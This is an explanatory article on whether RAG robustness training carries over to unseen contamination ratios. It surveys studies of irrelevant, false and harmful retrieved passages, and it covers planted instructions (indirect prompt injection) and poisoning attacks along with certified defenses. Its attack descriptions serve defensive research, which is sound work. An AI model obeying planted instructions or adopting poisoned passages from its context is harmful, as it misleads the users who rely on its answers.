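# Does training language models to resist contaminated context carry over to contamination ratios they never saw?

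## Mixed context, contamination ratios and robustness training

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. The model's own knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The fetched documents add what the model never learned, such as last week's news or a company's internal rules. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name and found that models with a searchable text collection wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model using its parameters alone.

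Search also returns bad documents, which may be irrelevant, wrong, offensive or written by someone who wants to steer the answer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, trace the problem to the collection, the retriever, and the step that cuts documents into pieces and joins them into one prompt. One response is context-robustness training, which trains the model further on prompts that contain bad material so that it learns to answer well anyway. The training data fix how much bad material there is, what it looks like and who wrote it, but all of these can change in use.

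### Five passages, two of them bad

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks, describes a standard RAG system as having two stages. In the first, an encoder turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, and a retriever returns the k documents whose vectors best match the question's. In the second, a language model writes an answer from the question, those k documents and an instruction.

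Suppose a user asks which album has the Pink Floyd song "Time", and k is five. The prompt might contain:

1. The track listing of *The Dark Side of the Moon*, with "Time" on it.
2. An encyclopedia entry on the song, which names the album.
3. An article about another band, Nirvana.
4. A page stating that "Time" is on *Wish You Were Here*.
5. A review of *The Dark Side of the Moon* that discusses "Time".

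The question and the two bad passages (3 and 4) follow an illustration in *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The other three passages represent what a working retriever would return. Each passage is one segment, and a prompt with both useful and bad segments is a mixed context. The contamination ratio is the number of bad segments divided by the total number of segments, r = b/n, which here is 2/5, or 40%. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for its Poisoned Context Testbed, a collection of questions with good and bad segments attached.

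Bad segments come in four broad kinds. Irrelevant ones do not help answer the question. They range from off-topic text, such as the Nirvana article, to on-topic text that lacks the answer, such as a history of Pink Floyd that never mentions which album "Time" is on. The word "distractor" covers both, but Tu and colleagues count them as separate defects, and *NOVA* (2026) divides its noise passages the same way.

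False segments give a wrong answer and can look almost exactly like good ones. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a language model edits true passages to add at least one checkable error to each while keeping most of the wording. Harmful or private segments, such as the hate speech and personal records that Wang and colleagues include, do damage if their content reaches the answer at all.

Planted instructions are text addressed to the model, such as an order to disregard the user's question. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. An attacker can also plant a false passage that contains no instruction, so a segment's type is separate from who wrote it.

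Learning to handle one kind of contamination may not help with another. A model can often reject the Nirvana article on its topic alone, but to reject passage 4 it has to compare the passage with the others or with what it learned in training.

### Ratio, count and length

Two bad passages in five and eight in twenty both give r = 40%, but the second prompt has four times as many passages of each kind and, if the passages are of equal size, four times the text. A model could cope with the first prompt and fail on the second for reasons unrelated to the ratio. Wang and colleagues, for example, use three good and two bad segments in their fixed-ratio experiments, but twenty segments in their sweep of ratios from 0% to 95%.

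With g good and b bad segments, the contamination ratio is r = b/(g + b), so raising r requires changing at least one of the counts. Adding bad segments also increases the total number of segments and the context length. Dai and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, three useful passages and measured how often its answer matched the reference exactly. It did so 51.4% of the time with two noise passages added and 41.8% with seven. The ratio rose from 40% to 70%, the number of bad passages from two to seven, and the total from five passages to ten, so the 9.6-point drop reflects all three changes together. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has a similar design, adding random documents to the top five results until they make up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the set. This takes roughly two, five and twelve extra documents, and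 the percentages don't count any useless documents among the original five.

The alternative is to replace good segments with bad ones. *MIRAGE* keeps the number of passages fixed and, in its mixed condition, fills half the list with corrupted ones, so topic and length barely change. The drawback is that adding false passages removes true ones. If the answers get worse, the model may have relied on the false passages or simply lacked the facts.

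A replacement probability sets the average contamination ratio, but the ratio varies from prompt to prompt. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), each retrieved chunk has a set probability of being replaced by a random one, and some runs retrieve only two chunks at 20% noise. A prompt with two chunks can only have r = 0%, 50% or 100%. On average, 64% of those prompts are clean, 32% are half bad and 4% are entirely bad. In general, the fewer passages a prompt has, the larger the steps between possible ratios. One bad passage is 5% of a set of twenty but 33% of a set of three. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that one false passage in three, the smallest possible contamination in a set that size, already shifts the answers of both models tested.

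Two studies separate some of these quantities. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt the same length. They started from questions that each come with twenty Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which hold the needed facts. They then removed distractors in steps and padded the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same articles. Most models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 hardly changed. The padding also shows how much r depends on what counts as a segment. For a question with three supporting paragraphs, r falls from 85% to zero once only those three remain, even though most of the prompt is still unhelpful text.

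*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) surrounded one source document with two or four distractors of similar length, either close to its topic or picked at random. For gpt-5-mini, on-topic distractors lowered accuracy by 3.0 points more than random ones when there were two, and by 4.1 points more when there were four. So the kind of distractor can matter even when the ratio and count are the same and length is similar. The effect is small, and gemini-3.5-flash showed the reverse with four distractors, scoring slightly higher with on-topic documents (72.6%) than with random ones (71.1%).

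Outside such experiments, the contamination ratio r is usually unknown. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between 5 and 100 documents as returned by two ordinary retrievers. Every model scored above 75% on all three robustness measures, which is better than earlier work with constructed distractors would suggest. Such a test is closer to real use, but it cannot show the ratio at which a model starts to fail.

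### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on prompts paired with target answers, adjusting its parameters to make each target answer more probable given its prompt. In ordinary question-answer tuning, the prompt contains only the question. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) adds documents to the prompt, some useful and some not, so that training resembles how the model will be used. The data can also include a second task. Tu and colleagues train their models both to answer and to label each document as helpful, off the point, irrelevant or false.

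Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory and computation needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 entries, less than 1% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen model to 4 bits per parameter so that a 7-billion-parameter model can train on one graphics processor.

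LoRA may also harm robustness less than full fine-tuning does. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on useful context only and then tested them on distracting context. On the easier datasets, LoRA often lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning. When the training data also included distracting context, the two methods performed about equally.

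### The noisy-example share

The contamination ratio describes a single prompt, while the noisy-example share is the fraction of training examples that contain any bad context. Papers use similar words for the two, so they are easy to confuse. Shen and colleagues, for example, train with a "distraction ratio" of 0%, 20% or 50%, which is a share of examples. Each of their examples comes with either useful or distracting context, so r within a prompt is always 0% or 100%. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) has the same pattern in its simplest setting, where each prompt contains one passage.

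| Training data | Context in each prompt | r within a prompt | Noisy-example share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues, single-step questions | One passage: top-ranked, low-ranked or random, with equal odds | 0% or 100% | About 67% |
| Shen and colleagues | Useful context or distracting context | 0% or 100% | 0%, 20% or 50% |
| Deußer and colleagues | Four passages: one useful in 70% of examples, none in 30% | 75% or 100% | 100% |
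| Tu and colleagues, at a replacement probability of 40% | Five passages, each replaced independently | 0% to 100%, averaging 40% | About 92% |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed ratio | Three good segments, two bad | 40% | 100% |

These recipes teach rather different things. In the first two, the model never has to choose between a good and a bad passage in the same prompt. In Deußer and colleagues' recipe, the model never sees a prompt without distractors, by design. Under Tu and colleagues' 40% replacement, only about 35% of prompts have exactly two bad passages and about 8% have none, so even a single nominal setting trains the model on a mix of ratios. A claim that a model "trained on 40% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the 40% refers to.

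### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test changes something about that source, and its results are informative only about that change. Tu and colleagues test on new questions, but with the same range of replacement probabilities and the same kinds of defect that they used in training. Their gains at high contamination are large, but the test is in-distribution with respect to the ratio, so it does not show how the model would perform at a ratio not used in training.

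Deußer and colleagues ran a test of the second type. They trained small models on questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rulebooks, after rebuilding the published data split because the same source documents appeared in both the training and test portions. Fine-tuning improved the answer scores of all three models they could adapt on held-out rulebooks, but the gains did not transfer to questions about Australian case law. Both findings need some caution because a model that received no passages scored within 0.011 of the full system on the same measure. The test changed the country and the type of legal text, so it measures transfer to new domains but not to new contamination ratios.

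### What would count as a yes

Whether robustness training generalizes is really three questions:

- **New proportions.** Does a model that trained at r = 40% hold up at 5% or 90%?
- **New formats and kinds.** Does practice with irrelevant encyclopedia paragraphs help with false ones, or with web pages and legal texts?
- **New adversaries.** Does the training help against adaptive attacks, in which someone studies the trained model's behavior and rewrites the planted text until it works?

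Yoran and colleagues define a model as robust if relevant context improves its performance and irrelevant context does not hurt it. By extension, robustness training generalizes if the model keeps its gain over the untuned model under conditions absent from training and does no worse than the untuned model on clean context. A smaller but still positive gain counts as partial generalization, while a negative gain means that training made the model worse under those conditions.

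The requirement about clean context matters because a model could meet the other requirements by ignoring its documents. In Tu and colleagues' results, the untuned Llama-3.2-3B answers 43.8% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieved documents, 26.5% with no documents, and 9.0% when false documents replace all five. A version that had only learned to ignore its documents would therefore gain 17.5 points when they are all false and lose 17.3 when they are ordinary. Their fine-tuned model scores 33.8% with all documents false and 48.4% with ordinary ones, so it has clearly learned more than to ignore them.

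Results at r = 100% should be considered separately because the context contains no good segments. Shen and colleagues want the model to answer from its own knowledge, while Deußer and colleagues train it to state that the documents do not settle the question. A high score at r = 100% can therefore reflect good memory or a tendency to abstain, neither of which shows that the model can pick out good segments when there are some.

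## How models without robustness training respond as contamination rises

A behavior curve plots answer quality against the contamination ratio, and the untuned model's curve is the baseline for judging any training. If the first bad segment causes most of the drop in quality, training only at r = 40% misses the steepest part of the curve. This problem does not arise if quality declines evenly, because the curve is then equally steep at every ratio.

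### Quality from 0% to 95%

In *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context* (2025), Wang and colleagues measured how response quality changes as contamination rises, using twenty segments per prompt. At each 5% step they replaced one good segment with a bad one, and they rotated segments through all positions to average out the effect of order. Response quality is the mean of two GPT-4o ratings, consistency (how closely the answer matches a reference answer in meaning) and cleanliness (how free it is of the bad content). They also ran a code task in which a model writes a function to compute a polynomial using helper blocks, some of which have subtle bugs.

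| Untuned model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | Share of the total fall in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 47.8 | 46% |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 31% |
| Llama-3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (code) | 100 | 90 | 83 | 78 | 65 | 58 | 38 | 16% |
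| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (code) | 97 | 95 | 85 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 76 | 10% |

If a model's score fell evenly over the nineteen steps, the first step would account for about 5% of the fall. It accounts for more than that in all five models, but their curves are otherwise very different. Llama-3.2 loses 7 points when the first segment is contaminated, then stays between 65 and 70 even when nineteen of the twenty segments are contaminated. Qwen2 loses 12.2 points at the first step and then declines slowly. Its curve is noisy, rising from 54.6 at 15% contamination to 59.3 at 25%, so differences of a few points between neighboring ratios mean little. Phi-2 falls by another 10.8 points between 75% and 95%, more than it lost at the first step.

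GPT-3.5-Turbo loses 27 points up to 45% contamination and another 35 between 45% and 95%. This does not fit Wang and colleagues' description of both code models as dropping sharply and then stabilizing once errors dominate. Qwen2.5-Coder fits better, but its sharp drop comes with the second buggy block, and it drops again at the very end.

The three models in the first rows are small, with fewer than 3 billion parameters each. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also showed an early drop, losing 23% of its response quality when one fake news item was added to twenty accurate segments.

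Part of the early drop may come from how answers are scored. A prompt with no bad segments gives the model nothing bad to copy, so the cleanliness rating becomes a meaningful test only when the first bad segment is added. A model could then lose points for repeating a false claim even if it also gives the correct answer. The published sweep gives only the average of the two ratings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 12.2-point drop comes from this.

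The kind of contamination matters at least as much as the ratio. In the experiments with r fixed at 40%, untuned Qwen2's two ratings average 83.4 with hate speech, 57.0 with fake news, 48.3 with private data and 29.6 with plain factual errors. The gap between the highest and lowest of these averages is about twice Qwen2's total drop as r rises from 0% to 95%. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to hate speech to the models' earlier safety training.

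### A rule borrowed from animal learning

To explain the early drop, Wang and colleagues adapt the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1970s account of how animals come to associate a stimulus, such as a bell, with an outcome, such as food. After each experience with stimulus i, the strength of its association, Vᵢ, changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γSᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the combined strength of all the other stimuli, αᵢ is how noticeable stimulus i is, β is the speed of learning, and λ is the total strength available. The coefficient γ, normally 1, sets how much the other stimuli count against stimulus i. An animal therefore learns a lot while the outcome is still surprising and little once existing associations predict it.

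For a language model, Wang and colleagues reinterpret Vᵢ as the probability that the answer draws on context of type i. They assume that the answer always draws on some type, so the strengths sum to about 1, and they set λ = 1. The other types then have a combined strength of Sᵢ = 1 − Vᵢ, and substituting this gives

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ[(1 − Vᵢ) − γ(1 − Vᵢ)] = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

The increment is proportional to 1 − Vᵢ. The less a type of context currently influences the answer, the more one extra segment of it adds. The remaining types shrink in proportion so that the total stays at 1:

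Vⱼ′ = Vⱼ(1 − Vᵢ′)/(1 − Vᵢ)

The preprint's formula for the increment divides by (1 − γ) where the algebra gives a multiplication. This makes no difference when fitting a curve at one fixed γ, because the regression estimates only the combined factor in front of (1 − Vᵢ). But it does change what γ means: at the usual value of 1, the correct formula gives no change, while the printed one divides by zero.

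Suppose αᵢβ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, so the factor is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The answer draws on good segments with probability 0.80, on advertising with probability 0.15 and on false segments with probability 0.05. One more false segment adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to the false share, raising it to 0.145. The other two shares shrink by a factor of 0.855/0.95 = 0.9, to 0.72 and 0.135, so the three still sum to 1. If the false share were already 0.60, the same segment would add only 0.04. With division, as printed, the factor would be 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and the false share would rise by 2.375, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

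The adaptation thus works only if γ is below 1. *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, a later article by several of the same researchers (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), returns to the standard rule, in which γ is 1. Under that rule, an extra segment has no effect if the strengths already sum to λ. The article instead supposes that a new or rare segment creates a large prediction error of its own. It presents this as an analogy, since a model's parameters do not change while it reads a prompt, and acknowledges that a full computational model does not yet exist.

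### How well the rule fits

The rule makes a fairly strict prediction about shape. Write k for the combined factor αᵢβ(1 − γ). Each added bad segment multiplies the influence of everything else by (1 − k), so n bad segments that start from no influence reach

V = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

If we also assume that answer quality falls in proportion to V, each drop should be (1 − k) times the previous one. Qwen2's first two drops are 12.2 and 2.7 points, so its curve should level off at about 58, but it falls to 47.8. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on code, drops of 10 and 7 points imply a plateau near 67, but the curve is below that by 50% contamination and ends at 38. Llama-3.2 fits well with k close to 1, which means the first bad segment does almost all the harm.

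Estimating k from only two drops is noisy, and a regression over the whole curve would give a different k and a closer fit. But that flexibility is a problem, because the rule can approximate most curves that fall and don't steepen. A k near 0 gives almost a straight line, and a k near 1 gives a single step.

Phi-2's late fall is harder to explain with the rule. One possible explanation is that each step of the sweep also removes a good segment. By the same logic, the last few good segments should have an outsized influence, so losing them would hurt most. This is plausible, and it also fits Qwen2.5-Coder's final drop of 8 points. But the rule would then predict a steep fall at both ends of the sweep, and the published update describes only the effect of adding a segment.

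Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficients by regression on points from the behavior curve, sampled with a separate set of prompts, and then used the fitted model to predict the curve from its starting point. They report a close match for three language models given two types of context. Because the prompts were separate, the match is some evidence that the curve is stable across sets of questions. It is weak evidence for the mechanism, since many formulas produce a curve that falls and flattens. Fitting on ratios up to 50% and predicting the rest would be a harder test, as would fitting on twenty segments and predicting forty. The second test may not be possible yet, because Wang and colleagues found that γ changes with the number of segments.

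### Error as a power of the distractor count

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, fit a different formula to a different task. They generated school-style math problems from graphs of quantities that depend on one another, then added 1 to 15 true statements about quantities the solution doesn't need. They tested six models on problems of two to five reasoning steps, with 100 problems per condition, and counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate equation was right.

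At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of final answers alone held up better. Yang and colleagues report that the error rate E grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the reported exponent is δ ≈ 0.11 on two-step problems and δ ≈ 0.49 on five-step problems. At those values, doubling the number of distractors multiplies the error rate by about 1.08 on the shorter problems and 1.40 on the longer ones.

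The larger exponent, 0.49, conflicts with the accuracies in the same paper. Grok-3-Beta's error rate at five steps rises from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, a factor of 1.42, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would put the error rate at fifteen distractors at about 215%. The exponent may describe only part of the range or a differently defined error, but it is not reliable for extrapolation.

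With any exponent between 0 and 1, each further distractor adds less error than the last, so the power law matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule on the early part of the curve. They differ after that, because a power law doesn't level off until the error rate reaches 100%. Neither formula really describes the effect of the ratio. If each reasoning step needs one statement, fifteen distractors make up about 88% of a two-step problem and 75% of a five-step one. Yet Yang and colleagues find that distractors do more damage in the longer problems, where their share is lower.

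### Measurements from 2026

Of the 2026 studies here, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* comes closest to a sweep of contamination ratios, although it tests older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses 100 questions about common misconceptions and three passages per prompt. The main measure is the override rate: of the questions a model answers correctly without passages, the share it gets wrong with them.

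| False passages | GPT-4o override rate | Llama-3.1-8B override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 (33%) | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 (67%) | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 (100%) | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Neither column shows a sharp early jump. GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly without passages, so it lost about three more of those answers with the first false passage, another three with the second and about eight with the third. Llama's dip at the end is a difference of one question. Surprisingly, the override rate was roughly 40% even with supposedly clean passages, so most of the errors at 33% contamination were already present at 0%. An automatic search chose the clean passages, which the study then cut to three or four sentences. The study suggests that some were noisy or incomplete.

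Newer models lose little accuracy when distractors are merely irrelevant. In the test by Luo and colleagues, gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly from the source document alone, 73.7% with two on-topic distractors (r = 67%) and 70.7% with four (r = 80%). Grok-4.3 fell from 74.4% to 73.3% and then 68.2%, and gemini-3.5-flash stayed within about two points of its starting score. In *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), adding random documents even raised the accuracy of some older models by up to 35%, while highly ranked documents without the answer lowered it.

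False context is much harder to resist. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer. When shown only a false passage, the models chose the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. Adding the correct passage, which lowered r from 100% to 50%, reduced the rate to 21.0%. This is an average over both orders; the rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A true passage about the wrong year, place or entity misled the models in 29.3% of cases on its own and 0.9% beside the correct passage.

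Stronger models also have trouble with conflicting evidence. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that GPT-5 reached the right conclusion in 61.5% of cases involving misinformation, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. They also found that models asked to summarize conflicting sources rely more on whichever comes first. The study did not vary the contamination ratio, so these figures don't show how accuracy changes as contamination rises.

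How often contaminated context misleads a model also depends on the subject of the question. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents overrode GPT-5.5's correct answers on 74 of 83 medical questions, but on only 12 of 46 legal questions and 2 of 18 about code. The gap between medicine and the other subjects is wide, though the legal and code samples are small.

The position of the useful passage can also hide the effect of adding documents. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-4B's accuracy hardly changed as the prompt grew from 10 to 30 documents, with the one useful passage always first. The test used only 40 questions. Going from 9 to 29 distractors also raised the contamination ratio only from 90% to 97%, so accuracy could still vary in almost any way at lower ratios.

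## Why a new ratio is a different problem from a new mix of examples

Suppose a developer trains a model at the two ends of the behavior curve, on prompts with no bad segments and on prompts with only bad segments. A half-contaminated prompt is not an average of these two kinds, so much of the theory of distribution shift does not carry over to contamination ratios.

### A half-bad prompt is not a blend

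Let P₀, P₁₀ and P₂₀ be the distributions of twenty-segment prompts with zero, ten and twenty bad segments. In an equal mixture of P₀ and P₂₀, half the prompts are clean and half are entirely bad. Half of all segments are bad, as in P₁₀, but no prompt has ten bad segments. Changing the mixture weights doesn't produce such prompts, because λP₀ + (1 − λ)P₂₀ gives them zero probability for every λ.

The argument also holds when the number of bad segments varies at random. Let G be the distribution of good segments and B that of bad ones. If a fair coin flip decides whether each of n segments is good or bad, the prompt distribution is (½G + ½B)ⁿ. An equal mix of all-good and all-bad prompts has the distribution ½Gⁿ + ½Bⁿ. With n = 20, only about one coin-flip prompt in 524,000 is all good or all bad. The two formulas agree only when n = 1, as in Yoran and colleagues' single-passage training. The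 share of noisy examples is therefore a mixture weight over whole prompts, unlike r.

A model can be perfect on all-clean and all-bad prompts and still fail on mixed ones. For example, a model might check only the first segment, then rely on the whole prompt if that segment is good, or ignore the documents and abstain if it is bad. This is the right behavior when the segments are all good or all bad. At r = 50%, though, the first segment is good half the time, and the model then relies on ten bad segments.

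Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a standard way to prepare a model for a new mix of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into m groups with distributions P₁ to Pₘ. They then look for the parameters θ with the lowest worst-case loss over all mixtures of the groups:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g · E_g[loss(θ)], with q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1

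The sum is linear in the weights q, so the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group. If a model's expected loss is below 0.1 on every group, it is also below 0.1 on every mixture. When the groups are r = 0% and r = 100%, this guarantee covers every share of noisy examples but no ratio between 0% and 100%. The first-segment model would meet the condition with zero loss on both groups.

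Low training loss on every group does not ensure low test loss either. On photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training data almost perfectly, so both reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group at test. With much stronger regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data so closely, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

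Training on every ratio brings them all within the guarantee. With twenty segments, r can take only 21 values, and if each value has its own group, any distribution of ratios is a mixture of the groups. Random replacement, as in Tu and colleagues' training, covers every ratio without explicit grouping, but it can leave few examples of some ratios. At a replacement probability of 40%, only about 1% of their prompts are entirely bad, compared with 59% at a probability of 90%.

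### Interpolation and extrapolation in r

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation as any mixture of the training distributions, and extrapolation as a weighted sum of them in which some weights can be slightly negative, as long as the weights sum to 1. Neither can produce P₁₀ from P₀ and P₂₀, because both give zero probability to prompts with ten bad items, and any weighted sum of zeros is zero. The paper's theorem that extrapolation is computationally much harder than interpolation applies to these weighted sums, so it doesn't establish how hard a new ratio is.

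In a footnote, Rosenfeld and colleagues mention that when the process generating the data is known, one can instead interpolate its parameters. The contamination ratio r is such a parameter. Testing at an unseen ratio is interpolation in r if the ratio lies between the lowest and highest training ratios, and extrapolation if it lies outside that range. Every other ratio is therefore extrapolation after fixed-ratio training at 40%, and interpolation after training at 0% and 100%. The first-segment model shows that interpolation in r does not by itself guarantee that resistance carries over to unseen ratios.

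Any guarantee for unseen ratios needs an assumption about how the segments of a prompt combine. The simplest assumption is that each segment adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, whatever else is in the prompt. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) observes that additive models extrapolate easily to unseen combinations but cannot represent interactions. A model must represent interactions to handle some contamination, such as a false passage that stands out only because the other passages contradict it.

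### Judging a segment by its content or by the majority

Some bad segments, such as the Nirvana article or a planted instruction, are recognizable on their own. If a model can label each segment correctly from the question and that segment alone, it can discard the bad segments, answer from the rest, and abstain if nothing useful is left. This rule works at every ratio.

A model trained only on sets of five segments, two of them bad, could learn to drop the two most suspicious segments instead of every bad one. Both rules give the same results on the training data, where contamination is always 40%. But at 0%, dropping two segments throws away two good ones, and at 80% it lets two bad ones through.

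If false segments look just as credible as true ones, the only clue left is disagreement between segments, and no rule works at every ratio. Suppose twelve segments name one album, eight name another, and the model knows nothing about the song. The contamination ratio r is 40% if the twelve are right and 60% if the eight are right. The prompt is identical in both cases, so the model must respond identically. Any rule that succeeds at 40% therefore fails at 60%, however well the model is trained.

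Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use the same symmetry to explain why estimation appears impossible once genuine data are no longer a majority. They get around this either by returning a short list of answers guaranteed to include at least one that is close to correct, or by using a few verified data points to choose among the candidates. In a RAG system, this could mean reporting both albums with their sources, or consulting one trusted discography. The list has to grow as the genuine share shrinks. For example, if only a quarter of a dataset is genuine, an adversary can arrange the points into four well-separated clusters, any of which could be the real one (*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, 2025).

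The limit of one half assumes that the false segments agree with each other. If eight segments give the true answer and the other twelve split evenly over six wrong ones, the true answer has eight votes and each wrong answer has two, even though r = 60%. Independent mistakes are often scattered like this, but an attacker can make every planted passage repeat the same claim.

The best way to judge a false passage also depends on what the model already knows. A model that knows the relevant fact can judge the passage by its content, while one that doesn't may have to rely on whether most of the other passages agree with it.

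### Huber contamination and the breakdown point

Robust statistics has studied this limit since the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the distribution of interest F with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution H with probability ε:

(1 − ε)F + εH

If the data points are segments, ε corresponds to r. The mixture is then over segments, as in the coin flips above, rather than over prompts.

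The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad points that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. The numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. Replacing 14 with a million moves the mean to about 200,000 and leaves the median at 12. One bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far however large the sample is, so the mean's breakdown point is essentially zero, while the median's is one half.

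Even an estimator with the highest possible breakdown point, such as the median, can give somewhat different answers at different contamination ratios below that point. If 5% of the points are bad and all lie far above the others, the median of the whole set is at about the 53rd percentile of the good points. If 40% are bad, it is at about the 83rd.

### Certified aggregation

A language model that reads all its passages at once offers no such guarantee, since a single passage may determine the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues limit this influence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. Their system, RobustRAG, takes a majority vote on multiple-choice questions. For free text, one version keeps only the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, then has the model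 answer from those keywords alone.

Suppose the system retrieves k passages and an attacker controls k′ of them. If the leading answer among the other k − k′ passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, the result is certified, meaning the attacker cannot change it whatever the planted text contains. With one planted passage in ten, a lead of six votes to two is enough. With five in ten, the lead would have to exceed five votes, but only five clean passages remain, so no result can be certified. Xiang and colleagues also find that certified robustness falls to zero at that point.

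On short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. The certificate guaranteed a correct answer on 38% of questions against any single planted passage in ten. The gap is large partly because a certificate must hold for the worst possible text. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with more than 90% in some cases against the undefended system. Separating passages also makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several of them, a problem Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

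The limit applies to votes, not segments. RobustRAG lets the model reply "I don't know" when a passage is useless, so the outcome depends on whether useful passages outnumber malicious ones. If ten passages include three useful, two malicious and five irrelevant ones, the contamination ratio r is 70%, but the correct answer still wins by three votes to two. With three useful, four malicious and three irrelevant passages, r is again 70%, but the correct answer loses. A behavior curve for mixed kinds of contamination can therefore be misleading unless the balance between the kinds stays fixed.

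More recent defenses keep the majority assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as vectors and aggregates them around a center that covers a majority. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document shifts the internal state of a separate encoder model, then keep the documents whose shifts are closest to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if fewer than half are poisoned and their shifts are far enough from those of the good documents.

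The second condition gets harder to meet as the ratio rises. In the proof, the spread of the good documents is multiplied by k/(k − 2k′), where k is the total number of documents and k′ is the number poisoned. With ten documents, this factor is 1.25 if one is poisoned, 2.5 if three are, 5 if four are, and undefined if five are. The measurements follow a similar pattern. With one or two poisoned documents in ten, the attack succeeded on less than 14% of questions, but with about four or more, it succeeded more often than the model answered correctly.

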